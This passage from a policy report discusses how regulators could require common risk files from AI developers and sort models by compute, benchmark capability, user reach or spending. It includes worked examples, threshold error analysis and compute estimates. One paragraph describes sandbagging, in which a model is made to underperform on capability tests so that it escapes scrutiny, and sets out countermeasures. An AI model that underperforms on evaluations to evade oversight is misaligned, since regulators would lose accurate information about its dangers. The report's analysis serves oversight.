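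A single word can decide whether compliance with a clause can be checked. Article 28b called for providers to document "non-mitigable" risks, so a provider could have left out a risk by arguing that it could in theory be reduced. Stanford's version covers any risk the developer has not mitigated. This is easier to check because a checker can usually find out whether a developer acted on a risk, but would struggle to establish whether mitigation was possible.

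### Small developers

Stanford would exempt students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups. Under the definitions in EU law, a provider places a model on the market only if it supplies the model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. A student who posts a model online as a hobby therefore also seems to be exempt. A new law could use the same test.

For small companies, making the work easier is better than removing the duty. The regulator can supply a form, free software that runs the tests and someone to answer questions. The Commission's 2023 compromise instead called for documentation "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". This is flexible, but a small firm has to guess which parts it can leave out. A short form that lists the omitted fields would be clearer.

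Small companies disagree about requirements on foundation models. The Stanford researchers noted that the French developer Mistral AI complained loudly about the burden of the Act, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology businesses, supported such requirements. Many small businesses use models built by others, and they benefit when the developer has to explain what a model can and cannot do.

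Concessions for small firms can also cause problems when those firms grow. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends some of the AI Act's measures for small businesses to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but face similar administrative burdens. A common file reduces this problem because a growing developer would keep the same basic duties and mainly face deeper checks.

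### Openly released weights

Article 28b treated open-source models like any others. Microsoft (2023) warned that this "one-size-fits-all approach" could create insurmountable barriers in the open-source community. It proposed exempting models that had not been deployed commercially from the duties on energy, quality management, registration, ten-year record-keeping and "appropriate levels" of safety and other qualities. But it proposed no exemption from the duty to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, the most important part of the article.

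Open models should not be exempt from these duties. Outsiders can test the weights, which is the usual argument for an exemption, but they cannot learn from them which dangers the developer considered or what it found before release. Withdrawing an open model is also close to impossible once people have copied it, so testing before release matters more than it does for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. Users can remove built-in safeguards too, as Google's paper mentions, so the developer should run the fixed tests with the safeguards on and again after a reasonable attempt to remove them.

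Open developers could save effort by publishing most of the file with the weights, which would serve both users and the regulator. They would send dangerous details, such as a successful method for getting weapons advice from the model, only to the regulator.

The law also has to identify who files. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository remains the provider. For a model built by a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company becomes the provider. It would then have to document a model it did not train, and might not be able to get all the information it needs.

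### Firms that modify someone else's model

A company that adapts a model can change the model's risks without knowing much about how the original developer trained it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that, under the EU's guidelines, the company may become the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change above the one-third threshold.

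For example, if the original model took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the modifier reaches the threshold at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu also lists fixed thresholds of one-third of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models and one-third of 10^25 FLOP for those with systemic risk. These help when the original developer has not published how much compute it used.

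A developer whose modifications exceed the threshold has to document only those changes, including the new training data. But if the modified model has systemic risk, the developer must meet all the top-tier duties and notify the European Commission. The Commission says this approach lets most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

The one-third rule is easy to apply and spares thousands of businesses from pointless filings. But it is a weak measure of danger, because a small amount of extra training can remove safeguards or teach a model a specialised and harmful skill. Google warned in its 2023 paper that developers can fine-tune large models towards higher-risk uses. The guidelines allow some case-by-case judgement, but a firm far below one-third has little reason to ask whether its change is significant.

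A regulator could keep the one-third rule for the full file and require a shorter file from anyone who changes a model's weights and supplies the result commercially. The modifier would run the fixed tests on the original and modified versions, then report the differences. Companies that only write instructions for a model, or connect it to their own documents, would not have to file. The shorter file could still cover a very large number of firms, so the regulator might sensibly begin with those that train on sensitive material, such as chemistry or computer security.

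### An illustrative file

Suppose a ten-person firm adapts an open model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions from industrial laboratories about storing and handling chemicals. The figures here are invented. The original developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for this model.

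The firm trains the model further on 200 million tokens of safety manuals, using about 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. This is 25,000 times less than one-third of the original compute, so under the EU guidelines the firm would almost certainly not become a provider. Under the shorter duty described above, it would file the following:

- Identity: the names and versions of both models, the licence, the release date and a contact.
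- Changes: the source of the manuals, the training method and the compute calculation.
- Risks: the firm keeps chemical weapons because its training data describe hazardous substances. It dismisses cyberattacks because the data contain no code and the hacking score did not rise. It dismisses loss of control because the service only returns text and cannot run programs, and manipulation because the persuasion score did not change. It adds a risk of its own, that wrong storage advice could cause a fire.
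- Tests: the original model refused 88% of dangerous chemistry requests and the adapted one only 61%. After adding examples of refusals to its training data, the firm got the figure back up to 86%.
- Remaining risks: the model still answers some dangerous requests, so the firm limits access to verified laboratories and reviews suspicious questions.

At an assumed staff cost of €60 an hour, the first file might take about six working days:

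| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and compute | 4 | €240 |
| Description of data and training | 8 | €480 |
| Risk list | 12 | €720 |
| Tests on both versions | 16 | €960 |
| Writing up and a director's review | 8 | €480 |
| Total | 48 | €2,880 |

Repairing the refusals might take another three days, but a careful firm would want to do that anyway. The estimate assumes that the regulator supplies ready-to-run tests. If the firm had to design its own, that work alone could take weeks.

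Updates could take more time in total than the first file. If the firm released a retrained version every month and each update took two days, it would spend 28 days on files in the first year, or a little over 1% of its staff's working time. The regulator could reduce this by requiring only the test results for minor updates.

### The risk of box-ticking

Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can encourage a box-ticking attitude, and the clauses recommended here are specific. A firm could copy another company's list of risks, change the name and have a language model write plausible reasons for dismissing every danger, and a light check would probably not catch this.

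Test results are harder to fake than reasons, because anyone with access to the same version can repeat the test. In the example, the firm also learned something new about its own product from the tests. It would also help if the form asked what result would change the developer's mind about a dismissed risk, which is hard to answer without some thought. A named director could sign the file, with penalties for statements that the director knew were false. Random checks of small developers would give them some reason to expect that someone will read their files.

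None of this will make every developer think hard about risk, and some files will be worthless when they arrive. They may still matter later, because if a model causes harm, investigators can compare what happened with what the developer wrote before release. A firm that dismissed the danger without testing for it will then have to explain why. The regulator should also record which fields its staff use, and delete any that go unused for two or three years.

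## Choosing the measure that sorts developers by risk

Once every developer files the same basic information, a regulator has to pick out the few whose claims deserve a closer check. Nobody can yet reliably measure the risk of AI models directly, so the regulator has to use something easier to measure that tends to rise with risk, such as training compute or a model's number of users.

### Four families of measure

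Bommasani, in *Drawing Lines*, grouped the options into four families in November 2023. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that Governor Newsom had requested, used the same four:

- Properties of the developer, such as its number of employees, its revenue or its spending on AI.
- Resources spent on training, such as compute, money, data or energy.
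- Tested properties of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.
- Impact in use, such as the number of people or businesses that use the model.

A regulator can judge each measure by how closely it tracks risk, what it costs, when its result is known and how easily a developer can manipulate it. Timing matters because a developer cannot take extra care over its training data if it learns only after release that stricter rules apply. Bommasani and colleagues also want outsiders to be able to verify the result. Citing an earlier AI policy in New York, they warn that when companies decide for themselves whether rules cover them, there may be little sign that anyone complies.

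| Measure | How well it tracks risk | Cost to measure | Known before release? | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount or revenue | Poorly, because small firms can build powerful models | Very low | Yes | Split the business into several companies |
| Spending on AI research | Fairly well for the leading firms, but it misses cheap models | Low | Yes | Move spending between companies |
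| Training compute | Roughly | Low | Yes, even before training | Leave some of the computation out of the total |
| Tested capability | Better, if the tests cover the right dangers | Moderate | Yes, but only after training | Make the model underperform |
| Number of users | Well for harms that grow with use, poorly for weapons and cyberattacks | Low for each company, but many companies must report | No | Spread users over several versions of the model |

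The best measure also depends on the law's purpose. Bommasani and colleagues suggest headcount or revenue if the aim is to protect start-ups, test results if it is to prevent misuse of particular capabilities, and impact if it is to prevent large-scale disruption. A regulator that wants to check developers according to the damage they could do to society would therefore prefer test results and impact, but these are the hardest to measure well.

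### The dispute over training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is currently the most suitable measure for a first selection. It is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training begins because they have to plan and pay for the hardware. Cloud companies can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold mostly spares small firms. Finally, compute is hard to game, because using less of it with the same methods will normally produce a weaker model, whereas a developer could often lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable.

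More compute reduces a model's "loss", its average error at predicting data. Models with a lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to be more dangerous, partly because people can misuse them for more serious purposes and more people rely on them. Heim and Koessler accept that each of these relationships is imperfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

As Heim and Koessler summarise it, Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) questions whether compute is a good proxy for risk at all and warns that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that Hooker overlooks the limited purpose such thresholds can serve, which is to identify the models that need a closer look, not to decide which safeguards those models need.

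Good evidence supports Hooker's side. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, although it was very unlikely to have crossed the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also improve when they have more time to work on a question, and training compute does not include the computation they use during that time. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would.

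Bommasani adds that different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute. A threshold high enough to single out the leading language models would probably miss image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which people have used to make pornography. Lowering it to include image generators would also bring in many unremarkable language models. Compute also doesn't reflect how a developer distributes its model, which strongly affects the harm the model does.

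Both sides agree that compute is a poor guide to risk, but they disagree about whether it is good enough for a first selection. If crossing the threshold only leads to a closer look, a false alarm does fairly little harm. A miss is more serious, because a dangerous model below the threshold never gets the tests that would expose it. Common duties would reduce this problem, since every developer would run the same short set of tests whatever its compute.

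Researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes three camps. Some researchers, including Heim and Koessler, think the thresholds are desirable if governments use them well. Hooker would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. Public comments on a draft of the California report were similarly divided, though everyone who discussed compute thresholds acknowledged that they had significant flaws.

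### Measuring capability with benchmark scores

EU law puts a model in the top tier if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, but does not explain how to compare capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) offer a method in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, but the study does not represent the Commission's position.

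The method relies on the fact that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Principal components analysis is a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores on which models differ most. In the researchers' data, this combination accounted for 69% of the variation between models, and they interpret it as general capability. The steps are as follows:

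1. Run a wide range of models on the same benchmarks. The researchers tested 33 models on MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options), GPQA-diamond (questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH, and HumanEval (programming exercises).
2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale. For each one, subtract the average score of all the models and divide by a measure of how widely the scores vary.
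3. Use principal components analysis to find how much weight each benchmark should have.
4. Calculate the new model's overall score by multiplying each standardised result by its weight and adding them up.
5. Compare the total with that of a reference model, which the regulator chooses as the borderline case.

In symbols, the overall score is the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ over all the benchmarks, where x is the new model's result, m the average, s the spread and w the weight. With the researchers' data, this simplifies to multiplying each result by the figure below, adding up the four products and subtracting 5.25:

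| Benchmark | Multiply the result by |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

Each result is a fraction between 0 and 1, and subtracting 5.25 gives the average model a score of zero. The reference model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scores 0.99.

Models can be tested in stages, since most do not need every test. Under the illustrative cut-offs that Hobbhahn and colleagues give, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The remaining models are tested on GPQA-diamond and MATH, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%, and only those that pass go on to the other benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest adding two benchmarks that test models as agents on longer software and machine-learning tasks. These benchmarks would come last because they cost the most to run.

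Here is how three invented models would fare:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 58% | 70% | 74% |
| GPQA-diamond | Not needed | 42% | 55% |
| MATH level 5 | Not needed | 50% | 65% |
| HumanEval | Not needed | 85% | 90% |
| Overall score | None | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Result | Drops out after one test | Below GPT-4o | Above GPT-4o |

Model C's score is 1.92 + 1.80 + 1.50 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 1.75, so it has high-impact capabilities if GPT-4o is the reference. The researchers chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and said that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. An early version of o1 scored 2.79 in their trial, and Model C would fall well short of that reference. The regulator can use the statistics to rank models but still has to choose the threshold for high-impact capabilities.

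The calculation may also be more complicated than necessary. All four benchmarks had nearly equal influence, so a plain average gives almost the same ranking. Model B averages 62%, GPT-4o 64% and Model C 71%, which leads to the same decisions. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a simplified version of this kind to a regulator who wants a method most people can understand.

The rankings were fairly stable when one or two benchmarks were removed. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.91 and 0.93 after removing any one benchmark and between 0.80 and 0.88 after removing two.

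Errors in the testing were a bigger problem. DeepSeek-R1, one of the leading models at the time, came third from bottom because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before it answered. The small and much older Llama 2 7B scored slightly higher in mathematics than the early version of o1, which is almost certainly a mistake. The researchers present the trial as a proof of concept with known failures, but a regulator that made the same error with DeepSeek-R1 would have put a leading model in the lowest tier.

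A developer might also make its model fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The cheap early tests make this easier, because Model C would only have to fall from 74% to 64% on MMLU-Pro to drop out at the first stage, even though its overall score would still be about 1.49. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid developers from training on the test questions, specify exactly how to run each test, and use the regulator's result if it was substantially better than the developer's with the same methods. They also expect developers to want high scores for their reputation, but this gives little protection when a company keeps a model for its own use.

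Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if discovering a dangerous capability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one. Requiring every developer to run the same tests removes much of this incentive, though developers could still avoid investigating dangers that the tests do not cover.

Finally, a model's general ability does not determine how dangerous it is. None of the four benchmarks tests whether a model will help someone make a weapon, and a specialised biology model might do badly at programming and still be dangerous. A regulator could use general benchmarks to find the most advanced models, as the EU definition requires, but would need separate tests for specific threats. It would also need newer benchmarks than these four, since the researchers already suspected in 2025 that the leading models had become too capable for HumanEval to measure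 well.

### Counting users

Bommasani considered impact the ideal basis for tiers, because the reason to examine some models more closely is their effect on society. The EU's Digital Services Act already applies its strictest rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A foundation model's users are harder to count because they often use it through another company's product.

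*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, sets out how a regulator could apply this criterion. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. People who only read an article written by AI do not count, because otherwise every major model would reach almost every internet user.

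Under their proposal, whoever makes the model available to users would do the counting, even if another company developed it. Each month, these hosts would report three figures for each model:

- the number of registered users who sent more than a set number of requests through a website or app;
- for services that do not require registration, the number of internet addresses that did so;
- the number of account holders who did so through an API, a connection that lets other software use the model.

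The API figure alone would be far too low, because one account might belong to a company whose app has a million users. That company would have to report its own users, and the regulator would add up the figures from all hosts.

Suppose a model's own chatbot has 2.9 million EU users in a month, another firm's search tool built on the model has 700,000, and the API has 9,000 customers. The total, about 3.6 million, would cross a threshold of 3 million. But if nearly all the search tool's users also used the chatbot, fewer than 3 million people would be using the model. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall. That is probably true for the most popular models but less so for those near the threshold.

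The proposal has two thresholds. The lower one would exempt hosts with few users from reporting. The researchers expect that if it were set in the thousands of users, hundreds of hosts would still have to report. A much higher threshold, probably in the millions, would determine when a model's reach counts towards systemic risk. Since nobody knows the current numbers, the researchers suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold.

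They reject two easier sources of data. Downloads, online mentions and search traffic show that a model is popular but not how many people use it in a given month. Surveys fail because most people know they use ChatGPT but not which model it runs on. But counting each model separately creates a loophole, because a company that frequently releases new versions could keep every one below the threshold. The regulator would have to add up the users of closely related versions.

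A regulator that sorts developers by reach will catch different dangers than one that sorts them by compute or capability. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. A model that slightly favours one political view has little effect on one person but could shift public opinion if millions use it, even if the model is not especially advanced. They think these harms are less severe than the worst effects of dangerous capabilities but are almost certainly happening already.

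Their definition leaves out an important part of systemic risk because it is based on how many people use a model, not what they use it for. A model that runs part of a payment network might have only a few hundred direct users and still do great damage if it failed. Bommasani had proposed that providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, declare in a public EU database which foundation models they depend on. The regulator could then see how many sensitive systems relied on each model, including open models whose developers cannot track their use.

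### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should single out large AI developers, not particular models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration. They argue that the leading companies and their budgets change much more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to revise the test less often.

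Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might combine two models that are dangerous only together. Rules that apply only to models above a threshold could miss all of these dangers. A regulator that supervises the company could examine its security, its staff vetting and its internal use of AI.

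Regulating the company also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, and requiring a full report after every small change would make little sense. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and separately before a decision that might create serious risks.

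Bommasani had firmly rejected developer properties as the measure less than two years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic were then young companies whose size by conventional measures was a poor guide to the influence of their models, while a large company in another industry might build only a narrow model for its own use. Bommasani and colleagues repeated the objection in 2025 and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a very influential model.

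This is a convincing case against headcount and total revenue, but a weaker one against spending on AI. A threshold of a billion dollars in research spending would include a young company with few employees and exclude a supermarket chain that experiments with chatbots. It would still miss a developer that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, and that they have no very good answer to this. They are less worried that companies will hide spending in subsidiaries, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and because there are so few leading developers that such tricks would be obvious.

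High spending is therefore a better reason to supervise a company than low spending is to ignore one. A regulator could examine the security and management of every developer with a very large AI budget, but it would still need some test of the models themselves to find dangerous ones at developers with smaller budgets.

### Giving each measure a different job

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that compute, capability and risk thresholds should not compete with each other, because each is suited to a different decision:

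- Compute is the first filter. It identifies models that deserve more scrutiny and perhaps some precautions, such as better security, but does not determine whether a model is safe enough to release.
- Capability is the main trigger for safeguards. If tests show that a model can do something dangerous, the developer must add protection or stop.
- Estimated risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, is the best basis in principle for high-stakes decisions such as whether to release a model. The estimates are still too unreliable to settle those decisions, so they should inform them and help regulators set the capability thresholds.

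Other industries use risk thresholds routinely. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable. These limits apply directly to the harm people care about and let a regulator treat different dangers consistently.

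To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, a regulator would decide how much risk is acceptable, map how a model could lead to harm, and work out what level of capability would push the risk over the limit. Suppose the regulator will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables a mass-casualty attack, and experts estimate that 50 people a year would try to use the model for such an attack. A model that solves 30% of a set of laboratory problems might give each person a one in a million chance of success, for a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is acceptable. If a model that solves 60% gives each person a four in a million chance, the yearly risk is about 1 in 5,000, which is too high. The capability threshold should then be between 30% and 60%.

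All these numbers are invented, and a real regulator would have little better evidence. If only 5 people a year would attempt an attack, the stronger model would also be well within the limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates, and this much uncertainty would make that easy. Even so, a regulator that does this exercise has to state its assumptions, which others can then challenge.

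### Combining measures

Since each measure misses something, most of these researchers favour a combination. Heim and Koessler suggest supplementing compute with capability tests, to identify the most capable models, and with user numbers, to identify the most widely used. A recital of the EU AI Act likewise calls for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold. The criteria for designation in the Act's Annex XIII include a model's size, training data, compute and reach. Under the annex, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

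How a law combines measures matters as much as which ones it uses. Suppose that compute and a capability test would each catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors were unrelated. A law that applied only to models that crossed both thresholds would catch 81% of the dangerous models and flag 1% of the harmless ones, while a law that applied to models that crossed at least one would catch 99% and flag 19%. In practice, the errors of different measures often overlap, so the difference would be smaller.

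If the result is only a few days of extra testing, it makes sense to include developers that exceed the threshold on either measure, but months of inspection are easier to justify for developers that exceed both. California's top tier includes only developers with both high compute and high revenue, so it leaves out companies with little revenue, however powerful their models are.

Every additional measure needs a definition, a source of data, someone to check the figures and a procedure for disputes. With more measures, developers also find it harder to predict their tier, especially under a list like Annex XIII, which does not specify the weight of each criterion. Bommasani saw potential in combined measures but advised governments to keep tiers simple and to test any proposal by listing which existing models would fall into each tier.

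Common duties would make it easier to combine measures, because every developer's file would already contain its training compute and test results. A regulator could look more closely at any model with unusually high figures for either. It could use spending on AI to decide which companies need checks on their security and internal use of models, and user numbers to decide which models need checks for bias and reliability. A popular but unremarkable chatbot would then get an examination suited to the harm it might do, without months of weapons testing. However, the regulator would have to maintain several lists of developers instead of one, so a small office might start with compute and test results and add user numbers once hosts begin to report them.

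## Setting the threshold and correcting its errors

A regulator that sorts models by a compute threshold will make two kinds of error. A false alarm puts a harmless model in the higher tier, and a miss leaves a dangerous model in the lower one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both, the regulator needs a better measure than compute or a way to correct individual mistakes.

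### The two kinds of error

Suppose a regulator has to sort 200 models, 12 of which are dangerous. Suppose also that dangerous models are more common at high levels of compute, but a few need very little compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Models | Dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 120 | 1 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 50 | 2 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 25 | 5 |
| Above 10^26 | 5 | 4 |

The errors depend on where the regulator puts the threshold:

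| Threshold | Models in the higher tier | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 10^25 | 30 | 21 | 3 |
| 10^24 | 80 | 69 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 captures another five dangerous models and 20 harmless ones, or four false alarms for every miss avoided. Lowering it again to 10^24 adds 24 false alarms for every miss avoided. The regulator should therefore lower the threshold to 10^25 if it thinks a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, but to 10^24 only if it thinks a miss is more than 24 times as bad.

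For example, a false alarm might cost €200,000 in unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €1 billion in damage would have an expected cost of €1 million, five times as much. Assuming closer checks would prevent the damage, the best of the three thresholds would then be 10^25. If the chance were 1 in 100, the expected cost of a miss would be 50 times that of a false alarm, and the best threshold would be 10^24.

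A real regulator does not know which models are dangerous, so it cannot calculate these ratios. But it can partly control how burdensome a false alarm is, because it decides what to require of the higher tier. Lighter requirements allow it to set a lower threshold.

Heim and Koessler compare thresholds by their distance from the frontier, meaning the largest current models. A threshold above the frontier covers only new models, whose abilities are the hardest to predict, but may miss risky models that already exist. A threshold at the frontier also covers today's leading models. One below the frontier gives a large margin of safety but burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler also suggest that regulators could lower a threshold by a factor of about ten as a buffer, because developers keep finding ways to improve models after the main training run.

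A separate threshold for one dangerous field can reduce misses without adding false alarms everywhere else. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on models above 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether this makes sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so many organisations could cross a low threshold. Data quality also matters much more to what these tools can do, which makes compute a poorer guide.

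### How many models each threshold covers

The EU set its initial threshold at 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then making, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California, New York and the July FRONTIER bill all use the same general threshold as the order, 10^26 FLOP.

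In July 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the EU threshold at the frontier and the US one above it. Epoch AI now estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50 times the EU threshold and five times the US one.

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 is the best available count of models above 10^25 FLOP. Only forecasts exist for later years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers the US threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers the EU one.

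| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | One officially reported, others estimated | None officially reported | Heim and Koessler |
| Mid-2025 | 33, with 22 more uncertain | 2 | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 103 to 306 | | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Start of 2030 (forecast) | | More than 200 | Epoch AI |

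If Epoch's central forecast is right, the US threshold will soon cover about as many models as the EU threshold did in mid-2025. The number covered by the EU threshold has probably risen considerably since. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

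The 33 models on Epoch's list came from only 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. A regulator that examines companies therefore has a much smaller caseload than one that examines every model. The two models above 10^26 were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, although Epoch called the Claude estimate speculative. Eight models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no compute figure, so more than two may have exceeded 10^26.

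Epoch made its forecast by projecting the compute of the largest training run from trends in spending, chip performance and training time. It then assumed that developers would spread compute over smaller models much as they had in the past, with an adjustment for how many models cluster near the top. The forecast covers only "notable" models, such as those that set a record or attract many users, and counts each main training run once. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, count as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. A law that counted every released version would cover more models than Epoch predicts.

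Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would have removed from the top tier 23 of the 25 models on the mid-2025 list that had a compute estimate, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Whether this would have eliminated 23 false alarms or created several misses depends on how dangerous those models were, which cannot be determined from their compute.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute with the same rule of thumb as the chemicals firm in the earlier example:

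training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Here is the calculation for three models of realistic sizes:

| Model | Parameters used for each token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Share of US threshold |
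|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6% |
| Large | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 379% | 38% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% | 3% |

The result for the large model matches Epoch's estimate for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is in the EU's top tier but well below the US threshold. The medium-sized model is below both thresholds. Its developer could take it past 10^25 at the same size by training it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

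A mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The formula counts only the parameters in use, so a very large model can need little compute. If the mixture-of-experts model in the table had a trillion parameters, a developer that mistakenly counted all of them would get 9.3 × 10^25, which is 31 times too high and far above the EU threshold. The correct figure is less than half that of the medium-sized model, even though the mixture-of-experts model would have 14 times as many parameters to store what it learns. DeepSeek-R1, one of the leading models of early 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model, and Epoch's list of models above 10^25 includes none from DeepSeek.

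A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware and how long it ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover both this approach and one based on the model's architecture, like the formula above. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or up to 1.9 × 10^20 a week. Chips rarely reach their top speed in training. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 A100s would need about 13 weeks to perform 10^25 operations. Since one calculation uses the model's design and the other uses chips and time, a regulator can ask for both and question the developer if the results differ by much.

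Deciding which computation to count is harder. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total includes computation for all activities meant to improve a model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training text written by another model). Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the research linking computation to performance concerns pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of, and that developers would otherwise have to recalculate the total after every small change. Those figures date from 2024, and developers have since used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, much more heavily. If this later training comes to use as much computation as pretraining, leaving it out could halve the total.

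Synthetic data can also decide a model's tier. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the developer of the medium-sized model used the 405-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens of training data, that would add about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would rise from 6.3 × 10^24 to just over 10^25, which would move the medium-sized model into the EU's top tier without any change to the model itself.

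Outsiders can rarely tell whether a model close to the threshold is above or below it. Where a developer published too little, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Nine of the 33 models on its list have estimates below 2 × 10^25. For one of them, Inflection-2.5, the developer said only that it had used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. That gives 8.4 × 10^24, just below the threshold, but Epoch put the model at 10^25 because it outperformed an earlier model that had used 10^25. In Epoch's wider database, even the estimates marked "confident" may be off by a factor of three.

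Regulators depend on the developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records could help, but each company sees only its own part of a job split between several clouds, and none sees work on a developer's own machines.

### How strong models stay below the threshold

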